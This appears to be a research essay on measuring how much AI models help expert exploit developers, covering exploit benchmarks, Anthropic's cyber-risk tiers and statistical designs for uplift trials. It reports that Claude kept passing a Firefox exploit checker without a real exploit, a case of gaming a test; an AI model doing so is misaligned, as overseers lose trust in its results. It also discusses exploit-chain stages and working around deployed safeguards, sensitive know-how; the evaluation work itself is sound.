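Anthropic's Firefox trial used a weaker target but gave the model more choice. Ben Asher and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a stripped-down copy of Firefox's JavaScript engine and the flaws it had found in the browser. The exploit had to read a secret file and copy its contents elsewhere, which a script in that engine should not be able to do. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in about 350 attempts, with varied hints about which code to examine. Five other Claude models produced none. The researchers had to tighten their checker several times because Claude kept finding ways to pass without a real exploit.

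Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control of the program in 29 more runs. In September, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 runs (98%).

In both trials, the engine ran without Firefox's process sandbox and other protections. In the complete browser, the sandbox would normally keep the attacker away from the file. The rise from two to 181 also doesn't mean that the model exploited 181 different flaws. The September version of the test has 50 groups of crashes, and the model has to choose a promising one, so many runs may have used the same few.

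Ben Asher and colleagues called the two successes a "capability floor" for what people could do with Opus 4.6, and expected attackers who worked with AI models to write exploits faster than ever before. Hacktron's April project supports the idea of a floor, since expert steering got the same model past V8's engine sandbox. But in ExploitBench's main set-up, the newer Opus 4.7 did not build any primitives outside that sandbox.

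This is the clearest public example of a model scoring low alone but succeeding in a project with expert help, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the expert. Hacktron's target was an old version of Chrome, and the model could use a second flaw to escape the sandbox. The project also cost $2,283 in model charges, compared with about $30 for an average Opus 4.7 run in ExploitBench.

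### What a failed chain is worth

Suppose a team needs 30 weeks to build an exploit chain for a phone: ten for the engine flaw, six for the engine sandbox, eight for the process sandbox and six for the kernel. Model A always completes the first two stages but never the third. Model B completes the whole chain in one run out of 20 and produces nothing usable in the other 19.

A test that counts only finished chains ranks model B, which scores 5%, above model A, which scores zero. But model A is more useful to this team, because a single run saves 16 weeks, less the time needed to check its work, while a run of model B saves 1.5 weeks on average.

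The team might still prefer model B if runs are cheap. Fifty independent runs would give it a 92% chance of producing at least one full chain, while the experts would still have to complete the last two stages every time they used model A.

Real tests contain runs like those of model A. In the Firefox test, Claude Opus 5 gained at least partial control of the processor in 218 of 250 runs and wrote full exploits in 131 of those. The 87 runs that reached only partial control, more than a third of the total, would count as failures under pass/fail scoring. An exploit developer might be able to finish many of them, though nobody has reported trying.

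A model's usefulness also depends on which part of the work a team wants help with. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as better than earlier models at finding flaws but substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. In another Anthropic test, which uses open-source programs and gives no clues about where the flaws are, Opus 5 earned some credit in 79.4% of trials and Mythos 5.1 in 78.7%, but Opus 5 took full control of only four targets, compared with 17 for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 is therefore much better for someone who can't write exploits, though a team that writes its own and only wants flaws to work on might hardly notice the difference.

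Safeguards widen this difference between experts and novices. Anthropic ran these tests with its safeguards off, but the public version of the same model, Fable 5.1, blocks exploit work while allowing searches for flaws in source code. A browser team could use the public model to search Chrome's source code, most of which is public, and write the exploits itself. A novice would have only a list of flaws.

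### Flaws, budgets and missing stages

Giving the model a known flaw makes a test harder than the real job in one way, but easier in another, because the model doesn't have to search for the flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that "the patch itself provides a roadmap to the bug", and some of the patches in ExploitBench include a small test that triggers the flaw. This part of the set-up overstates what a model could do against up-to-date software.

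The test is harder because the model can't switch to a more promising flaw. Public models in ExploitBench did best on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact format for compiled code on web pages. They built no primitives from flaws in the compiler that turns JavaScript into machine code. An expert who knew this would give the model WebAssembly flaws. GPT-5.5 succeeded on only one of the 41 flaws (2%), a WebAssembly flaw, but a team needs only one working flaw for each stage of the chain.

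The effect of the budget depends on the model. Lee and Brumley found that the public models' runs stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left, which suggests that more turns would not have helped much. Among the runs that reached each stage, Mythos Preview took an average of 63 turns to reach the faulty code, 139 to build its first primitive inside the engine sandbox and 206 to build one outside it. These averages, which come from Lee and Brumley's own data, don't show the roughly tenfold increase in turns from each step to the next that they argue for.

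For Mythos Preview, the limit may have mattered more. An average of 206 turns, with a wide spread, means some runs came close to 300, and the average leaves out any run that would have succeeded on turn 310. The runs also cost only $204 on average, so the $40,000 that XBOW spent on its Chrome chain would have paid for nearly 200 of them.

ExploitBench doesn't test the process sandbox or the kernel, the stages at which Anthropic's April chain needed human help. It also leaves out the work of making an exploit usable in an attack and reliable on versions other than the one tested. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model is close to a full chain. Nor can readers infer from a low score how much an expert could add at the stages where experts were most useful.

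Stage scores can exaggerate progress within the test, too. A flag stays earned once the model has shown it, and Lee and Brumley combine the flags from three runs. A model could get credit for reading memory in one run and writing it in another without ever doing both in one exploit. This scoring can overstate what a model achieves alone, but it is a fairer measure of what an expert would gain, since an expert could combine the best parts of all three runs.

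*ExploitGym*, a larger benchmark from several universities with contributors from AI companies, shows how much results depend on a test's rules. It has 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and counts only finished exploits. Mythos Preview produced 157 and GPT-5.5 produced 120, about three-quarters as many. The gap was wider in the main set-up of ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the flaws and GPT-5.5 on none. The standard version of ExploitGym turns off protections such as the engine sandbox, the barrier that stopped GPT-5.5 in ExploitBench.

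ExploitGym also requires the model to exploit the flaw it was given. Mythos Preview captured the secret that proves success on 226 tasks, but 69 of these didn't count because it had used a different flaw. The rule makes sense for measuring skill on a particular flaw, but it excludes results that an exploit developer would value, since a second way into the same program is useful in itself.

### How much stage scores recover

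Lee and Brumley designed their tiers to show where a model stops, so ExploitBench avoids the worst of the problem with models A and B. Bugcrowd concluded from the middle tiers that the public models are "not replacements for elite exploit developers" but can speed up skilled researchers' work. That inference is reasonable, although no researcher took part in the test and Bugcrowd makes its money from human researchers' work.

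The tiers don't measure how much time a model saves. A primitive inside the engine sandbox might save a specialist an afternoon on an easy flaw and a month on a hard one, but the model earns the same flags for both. Lee and Brumley did not have human developers work on the 41 flaws under the same conditions. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit for each of these flaws, which shows that the work has value but is a poor measure of the hours it takes. To measure the time saved, researchers would need to have experts do the tasks with and without the model.

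The gap also matters less as models improve. In the Firefox test, the most an expert could add to the success rate fell from more than 99 percentage points with Opus 4.6 to two points with Mythos 5.1. Readers can now mostly tell from solo scores whether people still add much at the JavaScript engine stage.

Those scores do not show whether a model can complete a whole chain without a specialist. Mythos 5.1 failed to run its own code in 46% of its ExploitBench runs, and even a model that always succeeded at the engine stage might need a specialist for a later one. Near-perfect scores on one stage are a reason to test the next, where testers can still learn about both the model and the expert.

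### How Anthropic words its cyber thresholds

AI companies use test results to decide which safeguards a new model needs. Anthropic sets out its thresholds in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how it meets its obligations under laws such as the EU's AI Act. The system card for Mythos 5.1 summarises the two levels of cyber risk.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Gives "meaningful technical assistance" to people running cyber operations | Conducts operations "completely and autonomously" |
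| Human role | Large-scale operations still depend on human input | None |
| Techniques | Known ones | Develops new offensive capabilities and adapts to keep its access |
| Worded around | Helping people | Autonomy |

Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but said the model was getting closer to Tier 2. The company had not yet seen it produce "novel offensive capability". This presumably meant new methods of attack, because Anthropic's models had been finding and exploiting new flaws since April. Carlini and colleagues had described the flaws that month as new but the techniques as well understood.

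The system card reports four tests of cyber capability for Mythos 5.1: ExploitBench, the Firefox test, ExploitGym and the test on open-source programs. The model works alone in all four. This fits the wording about autonomy in Tier 2's definition, but not the rest of it. Three tests start from known flaws, and none requires the model to run an operation from beginning to end or to keep its access to a system after defenders respond.

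Tier 1 is about helping people, but none of the tests includes a person. This hardly matters for Mythos 5.1, because a model that can write hundreds of exploits alone can clearly help a professional exploit developer. It would matter more for a weaker model that rarely finished an exploit but saved experts a lot of work, as Opus 4.6 may have done in March.

Anthropic tests biological risk differently. Its thresholds there also concern help, but people work with the model in some of the tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's November system card, which reports that 27 of 32 participants in two scenarios said they could not have completed their task within 16 hours without the model. Their answers are opinions and don't measure how much the model helped, but the cyber tests for Mythos 5.1 don't include even opinions of this kind.

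The two cyber tiers also leave a gap where the assisted route would fall. A team that used a model to find new flaws and build new browser chains, but made the important decisions itself, would go beyond the known techniques that Tier 1 describes. The model would not reach Tier 2, because it would still depend on people. Tier 1 doesn't distinguish between degrees of help either. A model that saved a team one afternoon per chain and a model that let it build five times as many chains could both fall under Tier 1, although the second would lead to far more exploits.

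## How to measure the uplift AI gives expert exploit developers

Researchers usually run a randomised controlled trial to measure how much something helps people, with chance deciding who gets the help. When the help is access to AI, they call the trial a human uplift study. Exploit developers are harder to study than most people because there are few of them, their projects can take months, and many keep their methods secret.

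### Uplift and complementarity

Expert uplift is the change in an experienced developer's output caused by access to AI. Complementarity is the amount by which a human and AI together outperform the better of the two working alone. If Y is any outcome for which more is better, such as the chance of finishing a chain within a time limit, then:

uplift = Y(human with AI) − Y(human)

complementarity = Y(human with AI) − max(Y(human), Y(AI))

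The table applies both formulas to the imaginary expert and models from the weakest-link argument. Each percentage is the chance of completing a four-stage chain.

| Who does the work | Expert alone | Model alone | Together | Uplift (points) | Complementarity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven model; whoever is better takes each stage | 24.0% | 3.6% | 35.3% | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Stronger model does everything | 24.0% | 65.6% | 65.6% | 41.6 | 0 |
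| Stronger model, but the expert insists on the kernel stage | 24.0% | 65.6% | 51.0% | 27.0 | −14.6 |

Uplift is largest when the expert contributes nothing and leaves the work to the stronger model. It is still 27 points when the expert makes the model's results worse. A trial that only compared experts with and without AI would find a benefit in both cases. Uplift determines how many more chains existing teams can build, but whether those teams can do something a model can't yet do alone depends on complementarity.

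*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing at least three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The people working alone keep their ordinary tools, such as search engines and documentation. Without the AI-alone condition, researchers can't tell whether a person collaborated with the model or just passed on its answer.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer ratios to differences, so they divide performance with AI by performance without it. A result of 5 means performance was five times as good with AI. The ratio becomes infinite if nobody succeeds without AI, which they treat as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. In a trial of full chains with a one-week limit, an infinite ratio might only mean that a week is too short for anyone to build a chain without AI.

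The model working alone should have the same total budget as the expert and model together. For Hacktron's April project, the whole $6,283, including the money for Pedhapati's time, would go toward the model's own attempts.

Researchers should also compare results target by target. Suppose an expert can exploit five of ten flaws and the model can exploit the other five. Together they can exploit all ten by dividing up the list, which gives a complementarity of 50 percentage points. That is a real gain for a team, but it doesn't show that the expert can help when the model is stuck.

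Testing the novice route requires a fourth condition, in which programmers with no exploit experience use the same model on the same targets. The essay *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes this kind of comparison between highly skilled and less skilled users. If both groups did equally well, the experts' skill would be adding little.

### No AI, or last year's model

Measuring what experts can do without AI is becoming difficult. *Cyborg evals*, an earlier essay in the same series, compares this to the difficulty of finding uncontaminated steel. Steel made since the atomic tests of the 1940s and 1950s is slightly radioactive, so makers of some scientific instruments use older steel salvaged from shipwrecks. Engineers who depend on AI are similarly "contaminated", because they would be slower without it than engineers were before it existed.

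Suppose a task took 8 hours before AI, and now takes 20 hours without AI and 5 hours with it. A trial run today would find that AI makes people four times as fast, but people using AI are only 1.6 times as fast as they were before it existed.

*Cyborg evals* recommends comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one. Experts are more likely to agree to this, and the result helps a company decide whether to release a model. But it measures only the gain from one model to the next. If three successive models each made experts 1.5 times as fast, the total gain would be about 3.4 times, assuming the tasks and the experts' skills stayed comparable. According to the later essay, AI companies train new models on the tasks that engineers find valuable now, so a trial using those tasks may exaggerate the gain across the rest of the job.

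The no-AI condition also matters less as models improve. Once a model alone outperforms an unaided expert, the expert's solo score no longer affects the formula for complementarity. A trial that only tests whether experts still add something could then omit that condition and use the experts' time for the others.

Researchers have to state clearly which comparison they chose. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies and found that their control groups varied widely. Some groups could only search the internet, while others had other software or could consult human experts, so an "uplift of two" means something different in each case.

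### A trial from recruitment to scoring

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new model speeds up turning a known browser flaw into a reliable exploit. Each expert attacks two targets, one with the new model and, for comparison, one without AI.

Researchers first have to decide who counts as an expert. They could require candidates to have written at least one working exploit against a browser or kernel, then give each candidate the same short task. They should record the results, and each candidate's experience with AI, before assigning anyone to a condition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines, recommends this and advises randomising within groups of similar skill, so that chance doesn't give one group most of the best people.

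The next step is to find pairs of targets of similar difficulty. Flaws that software makers have already fixed are the safest choice, but they should be newer than the model's training data and have no published exploit. Experts outside the trial can rate each target's difficulty, and a small pilot can check the ratings. Because no match will be exact, each expert should be randomly assigned which target in a pair to attack with AI. A poor match then adds noise to the result without biasing it toward either condition.

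How hard the targets should be depends on what the trial measures. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had never done laboratory work. It recommends tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI, because easier tasks leave little room for improvement. This suits a trial of novices that records only success or failure, but a trial that times experts needs targets that most of them can finish with or without AI.

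In a crossover trial, half of the experts use AI on their first target and the other half use it on their second. Each expert is compared with themselves, so differences in skill between experts largely cancel out.

Every expert gets the same limit, say 80 working hours per target over two weeks. But working hours are hard to count when AI agents work unattended. In a trial by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, some software developers had trouble reporting their time because they did unrelated work while an agent was busy. An exploit trial should therefore record the expert's hours, the days that pass and the amount spent on the model separately. If AI halves the expert's hours but leaves the number of days unchanged, each chain arrives no sooner, though the expert may be able to run two projects at once.

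Software on the trial machines should log commands, requests to the model, the model's exact version and every intermediate exploit. Researchers can then check whether experts used AI when assigned it and avoided it otherwise. The main analysis should still compare the conditions as assigned, because leaving out people who ignored the AI would undo the randomisation. The logs could also show whether the expert or the AI came up with the idea that got a stalled project moving, which Anthropic's account of its April exploit chain leaves out.

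A program can do most of the scoring, as it does for ExploitBench's tiers. Human judges can score the rest without knowing which exploits involved AI, if someone first removes comments and file names that might reveal it. The experts themselves will know whether they are using AI. Some may work harder without it to prove that they don't need it, which would make the uplift look smaller, while others may become discouraged, which would make it look larger.

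The researchers should also choose the main outcome and write down their analysis plan before the trial begins, so they can't try several outcomes and report the most impressive. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes keep these plans in restricted registries when publishing them could reveal dangerous methods.

### What to count

Time to each stage is probably the most informative outcome, but it can mislead because usually only people who finish one stage start the next. If AI helps weaker experts get past the engine flaw, they then attempt the engine sandbox and raise the average time there. AI may therefore seem to slow down the sandbox stage when it has only let more people attempt it. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the task into segments that people can attempt even after failing the previous one. In an exploit trial, every expert could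 start the sandbox stage with the same working primitive.

Counting completed stages is useful when few people finish, since it captures partial progress. The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found clearer signs of a benefit in intermediate steps than in finished procedures. But stages differ in difficulty, so completing two out of four doesn't mean half the work is done.

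Developing an exploit quickly matters little if it often crashes. The researchers could require an exploit to work in at least 18 of 20 runs before they stop the clock. An exploit that works 95% of the time would pass this test about 92% of the time, while one that works 70% of the time would pass about 4% of the time. They would have to limit resubmissions, because even an unreliable exploit would eventually pass by chance.

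Chains per person-year, the number of finished chains divided by the years of work that went into them, is the outcome closest to the prediction, but it is also the hardest to measure. Suppose teams average two chains a year without AI and four with it, with chance variation around those averages. A trial would need about 12 teams in each condition for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. Few of the 40 or so surveillance vendors that Google was tracking would volunteer for such a trial.

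Researchers can't simply calculate chains per person-year from the time saved on tasks, because people change what they do when AI makes some work cheaper. In a May 2026 note, METR (2026) distinguishes three measures and shows that, under simplifying assumptions:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Old tasks are the ones people did before AI, and new tasks are the ones they choose once they have it. In one of METR's examples, an engineer divides the day between documents and code changes, and AI makes the code changes five times as fast. The same engineer using the same AI has a productivity gain of 67% measured on the old tasks, 124% by value, and 200% on the new tasks.

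Exploit chains are a special case because a team can't make up for a missing kernel exploit by writing more engine exploits. If it keeps building the same type of chain, its gain in finished chains will be close to the uplift on old tasks, the lowest of the three. A team that can switch to targets where AI helps more will gain more. METR also warns about work that people do only because AI has made it easy. In this field, that could include writing exploits that nobody wants to buy. Such work raises the uplift on new tasks without adding much value.

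### Experts who never finish

Some experts will reach the 80-hour limit without a working exploit. Their completion times are censored, meaning we know only that they exceed 80 hours.

Suppose ten experts work in each condition. Without AI, four finish, after 20, 30, 40 and 60 hours. With AI, nine finish, after 10, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 75 hours. Averaging only the finishers' times gives 37.5 hours without AI and 42.2 with it, so AI seems to slow experts down, even though more than twice as many succeeded with it. Counting every unfinished attempt as 80 hours gives averages of 63 and 46 hours, a saving of 27%. That estimate is still too low if some of the six people who failed without AI would have needed hundreds of hours.

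Survival analysis uses the unfinished attempts without inventing completion times for them. The simplest method plots the share of experts who have not yet finished at each hour. Half had finished by hour 40 with AI, but fewer than half had finished by hour 80 without it, so AI cut the median time in this sample by more than half.

To estimate the effect more precisely, the researchers can fit a model such as:

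log(time) = a + b × AI + the expert's own level + chance

Here AI is 1 when the expert has it and 0 otherwise, and e^b is the ratio of completion time with AI to completion time without it. A b of −0.69 means AI halves the time. For an expert who finishes at hour 30, the calculation uses the probability of finishing at that moment, and for one who is still working at hour 80, it uses the probability of needing more than 80 hours.

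This works for people who reach the time limit, but not for those who give up because the task looks hopeless. In METR's trial, some developers were less likely to complete tasks on which they could not use AI, and one completed none of them. If the model assumes that someone who quits at hour ten was as likely to finish later as someone who kept working, it will underestimate how long work takes without AI. To check for this, researchers can repeat the analysis with everyone who gave up counted as still unfinished at hour 80. They should also report the share who finished, because some experts might never exploit a particular flaw, however long they had.

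### How many experts a trial needs

For a crossover trial that compares the logarithms of completion times, the approximate number of experts is:

n ≈ 7.85σ²/δ²

The effect, δ, is the average difference in log time between the two conditions. It is 0.69 if AI halves the time and 0.29 if AI reduces it by 25%. The standard deviation of the within-person differences is σ. The figure 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of reporting one when there is none.

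With σ = 1, the trial needs about 17 experts to detect a halving of the time and about 95 to detect a 25% reduction. A σ of 1 is a lot of noise, but it seems realistic for exploit work because one flaw may be much harder to exploit than a judge expected. Even if AI typically halved the time, about a quarter of the experts would, by chance, be slower with it on their two targets.

A trial in which each expert worked under only one condition would need many more people. Suppose luck with the target accounts for all the variation within each expert's results, and skill varies between experts with a standard deviation of 1. Detecting a halving would then take about 100 experts instead of 17.

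Some researchers propose stricter statistical standards than usual. Vaccaro and colleagues want a 95% chance of detecting an effect large enough to matter for safety, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead sets the risk of a false positive at 0.5%, because wrong findings would set bad precedents in a new field. The two proposals lead to nearly the same sample sizes.

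| Standard (σ = 1) | Five times as fast | Time halved | Time cut by 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of detection, 5% false-positive risk | 4 | 17 | 95 |
| 95% chance of detection, 5% false-positive risk | 6 | 28 | 158 |
| 80% chance of detection, 0.5% false-positive risk | 6 | 28 | 161 |

Small trials need two to four more people than the formula gives. A trial also needs more people if some experts don't finish, because a pair of unfinished attempts provides little information about which condition was faster.

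There is no public count of the people who can build full exploit chains. If 40 surveillance vendors employed five each, there would be 200 such people, and a trial would need almost half of them to detect a 25% reduction in development time. Studies of security professionals tend to be much smaller. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus, an AI safety research firm, that used ten professionals. With ten experts and σ = 1, a crossover trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI cut development time by at least 59%.

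A trial that small could still test for gains as large as the thirtyfold gain XBOW's estimates imply. If even a tenfold gain were typical, about five experts would be enough to detect it. The shortage of experts mainly prevents researchers from measuring moderate gains, which could still matter to a company that builds two chains a year.

Giving each expert more targets also reduces the number of experts needed. If AI helps all experts about equally, using four targets per condition instead of one would reduce that number from 95 to 24. But each expert would work for 16 weeks instead of four, so the total work would be almost the same. If AI helps some experts much more than others, extra targets help less, because the researchers still need enough people to estimate the average uplift.

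Hacktron's post allows $200 an hour for Pedhapati's time. At that rate, 17 experts working 160 hours each would cost $544,000. Ninety-five experts would cost just over $3 million, which is about the top of Crowdfense's price range for a single mobile Chrome chain. But money may not be the main obstacle. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* identifies a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can organise trials, as the main barrier to running more of them.

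### What could distort the result

Experts get faster with practice, so they are likely to do better on their second target. Randomizing which condition comes first spreads this advantage across both conditions. It doesn't help if an expert learns a technique from the model on the first target and then uses it without the model on the second. The work without AI would then be faster than it should be, and the trial would understate the uplift. Researchers can check for this by comparing only the first targets, but they then lose most of the benefit of testing each expert in both conditions.

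The experts who depend most on AI may refuse to work without it. METR ran into this problem even though its developers chose their own tasks. In its surveys, 30% to 50% of them said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR concluded that the trial was probably missing both the most enthusiastic users and the tasks on which AI helped most, so its estimate was probably too low. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made recruitment harder. Higher pay, shorter sessions, and a comparison with last year's model instead of no AI could help.

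Private techniques are a problem specific to this field. A developer who knows an unpublished way past a mitigation may finish one target in a day and take weeks on another that was meant to be equally hard. The same developer may refuse to use the technique while software logs every command, or to describe it to a model that runs on another company's computers. The trial would then underestimate experts both with and without AI. Keeping the logs on the expert's own machine would help, as would running an open-weight model there, but if that model is weaker, the trial would no longer measure the uplift from the stronger one.

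Skill with AI also varies. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected little uplift for someone who had never used such tools, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. An excellent exploit developer could easily be a beginner at directing dozens of agents. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, suggests training both groups, since participants may use AI too little or too much. Training also changes what the trial measures, from what experts gain now to what they could gain once they know the tools.

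The model can change while the trial is running. A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests while keeping the same name, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Researchers therefore need the model's developer to keep one version fixed for the whole trial. Even then, the results may soon be out of date. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length would grow almost sixfold during a one-year trial.

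Trials of individuals also don't measure how AI changes a team's output. Suppose an engine specialist can finish four exploits a year and a kernel specialist two. If AI doubles the engine specialist's speed, an individual trial will correctly show a large uplift, but the team will still build two chains a year because each chain needs a kernel exploit. The team could also gain more than an individual trial shows, if AI lets the engine specialist take over some of the kernel work. To measure either effect, researchers would have to assign whole teams to conditions, so the sample-size example would require 17 teams instead of 17 experts.

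### Cheaper designs

Researchers can avoid the longest part of the trial by testing one stage at a time. For example, every participant could start with the same unreliable exploit and have two days to make it reliable. An expert could complete eight such tasks in about three weeks. The trial would still use random assignment, so it could establish how much AI speeds up that stage. With results for every stage, researchers could estimate the effect on a whole chain using the formula for partial speedups. The estimate would still leave out the work of choosing flaws and fitting the exploits together, where Hacktron's and XBOW's accounts suggest human judgement mattered.

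Time-stamped logs from real projects do cover that work. An analysis in METR's *Notes* used 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to look for an upper limit on the productivity gain. Logs tend to give an upper limit because people use AI for the tasks it does well, including some they would otherwise have skipped. Logs from an exploit project can show when the model got stuck, what the expert did about it and how soon progress resumed, but not how long the project would have taken without AI.

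Before-and-after records are cheaper still, because they often exist already. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for changes in the rate of discovery after January 2026, when AI's effects might have become visible. Firefox had 342 flaws recorded in 2026 by 4 August, compared with 210 in all of 2025. Databases of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly. These records can show that something changed, but not whether experts with AI or models working alone caused it. A single company's records, such as XBOW's two attempts at Chrome, also mix the effect of AI with that of practice.

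A staggered release would make before-and-after records more useful. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommends studying products that companies release to some customers before others. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April. Researchers could have compared the change in output at organisations with early access to the change at similar organisations that were still waiting:

effect ≈ (after − before, with access) − (after − before, without access)

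This controls for trends that affect everyone, such as new mitigations or better public tools. But Anthropic did not choose the organisations at random, and those with the strongest security teams might have improved faster anyway.

Researchers can also ask each expert to privately give a low, middle and high estimate of the hours every stage takes with and without AI, then check some of the estimates against timed work. These estimates are useful for planning a trial, because they show which stages need testing and give a first guess at σ, but they are a poor substitute for the trial itself. When METR (2026) surveyed people about AI's effect on their work, the median reported gain was threefold in speed but only 1.4-fold to twofold in value, so the wording of the question matters. Specialists can also be wrong about other people's uplift. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did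 Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares predictions with the outcome of a biology trial. According to METR (2026), that outcome surprised most domain experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting the uplift from new models using their benchmark scores and the results of earlier human trials. This would avoid repeating a trial for every release, but it requires enough earlier trials to establish how scores relate to uplift. It would also have to account for cases where a model's score when working alone rises while the expert's contribution disappears.

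The most promising inexpensive way to test whether experts and models complement each other may be to give a model expert hints that reveal different amounts. The researchers let the model work alone until it gets stuck, save that state and start many copies from it. Some copies get no hint, some get a scripted reminder to keep trying, some are told which part of the code matters, and some are told the name of a technique. If 2 out of 50 copies succeed after the reminder and 40 out of 50 succeed after being told the technique, the improvement came from the expert's knowledge rather than from extra persistence. This test could have shown whether Claude needed Calif's four-word hint or was about to solve the problem anyway.

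One expert can write hints for dozens of targets, and each additional run of the model uses only tokens, so the shortage of specialists matters much less. But this design measures what the model lacks, not how much time an expert saves. The hints also overstate the expert's skill if the expert has already seen the solution. The expert should therefore have only the model's transcript and limited time to read it, as on a real project.

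## What existing human studies show

No published trial appears to have compared browser or mobile exploit developers working with and without AI. RAND, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have run or commissioned trials, but with other kinds of participants. AI companies, or contractors that test their models, such as Irregular, may have private results. The closest public evidence comes from hacking competitions, attacks on test networks, reverse engineering and ordinary programming.

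### Teams and agents in a live competition

In a capture-the-flag competition, teams attack deliberately vulnerable programs and files, and prove each success by submitting a hidden string, the flag. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (February 2026), Tang, Janis and colleagues studied a 24-hour contest on a university campus. Its 17 challenges were new, so nobody could have seen the solutions before. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study. Most were undergraduates, 17 had never competed, and only three rated themselves highly enough to count as experts. They could use a chat assistant built on three Claude models. The researchers logged these conversations and also ran four autonomous agents, using the same models, on the same challenges.

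The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It took about four hours to run and cost less than $100. Claude Code would have come third with 4,600. The software around the model made a large difference. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best agent solved 12 challenges and the worst solved three.

The contest was closer to a comparison of two ways of using AI than of people against AI, since many of the competitors were using the same models as the agents. The agents ran commands themselves, while the competitors mostly copied commands from the assistant to their own computers and pasted back the output, typically within 23 seconds. They worked so quickly, and rejected so few of the suggested commands (under 1%), that they added delay but not much judgement.

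Before the contest, most participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but they most often gave it the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". Some of the weakest teams did so repeatedly in the same conversation, which worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' requests in general. Experience with AI seemed to make up for some missing knowledge of hacking. Among participants with plenty of AI experience but little hacking knowledge, 64% reached middling or high scores. Of the three who knew a lot about hacking but had little AI experience, two solved at most one challenge, though three people are too few to generalise from.

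People were more useful after the contest. The best agent's developers returned to the five challenges it had failed, watched it work and stepped in when it got stuck. The agent then solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700 and put it in first place. On one of the two, it had used up its budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine with no display. Someone with reverse-engineering experience told it to read the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later prompted it to look at more of the code.

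In Tang and colleagues' study, the agent solved two more challenges with a few hints from experts than it had alone. But it also got another attempt at each challenge, and they did not test whether it would have solved either of the two without hints. The experts also knew which challenges it had failed. The two extra solves were worth 800 points together, so by the contest's scoring one was easy and the other medium. The only hard challenge that the agent had failed remained unsolved.

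Competitors know that every challenge has a solution, that it usually takes hours, and that it needs to work only once. Professional chain builders can't assume any of these things. Most of the people in this study were students.

### One beginner and 29 earlier competitors

Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, studied something closer to the novice route, but with essentially one participant, an undergraduate with about six years' experience running computer systems and none in hacking. The student used CAI, an AI agent framework, on five challenges from the previous year's Austrian national competition. For comparison, the researchers surveyed 29 people who had tried that year's challenges.

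The student solved four of the five challenges, but three of those four had high success rates in the survey. Everyone who reported trying two of them had solved them, and 89% had solved a third. One challenge took the student an hour, compared with an average of 2.3 hours in the survey. The only one that involved exploiting memory in a compiled program took seven hours, compared with 1.8, partly because CAI could not use the debugger properly and the student had to do a calculation by hand. The student had not solved the fifth challenge after ten hours and 20 attempts.

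This result is almost no evidence about novices in general. The student was one of the paper's two authors and had already practised with CAI on five other challenges. Nobody knows how the student would have done without AI. The 29 competitors volunteered for the survey and reported their own times, and only four answered for each of the two hardest challenges. About two-thirds already used AI in their work, so they can't serve as a comparison group without AI. Schachner and Wachter acknowledge the limits of a single case and ran no significance tests. The study shows that a technically experienced beginner can get through entry-level challenges with AI, but these are much easier than building a browser exploit chain.

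### Randomised trials of attackers

RAND, an American research institute, ran a much larger trial for AISI, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three attacks. Half the participants had access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. All were novices or people with some technical background, because AISI wanted to know about attackers below expert level. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the estimated effects of AI access were too small to distinguish from chance. The models also refused requests from half of the participants who had access to them.

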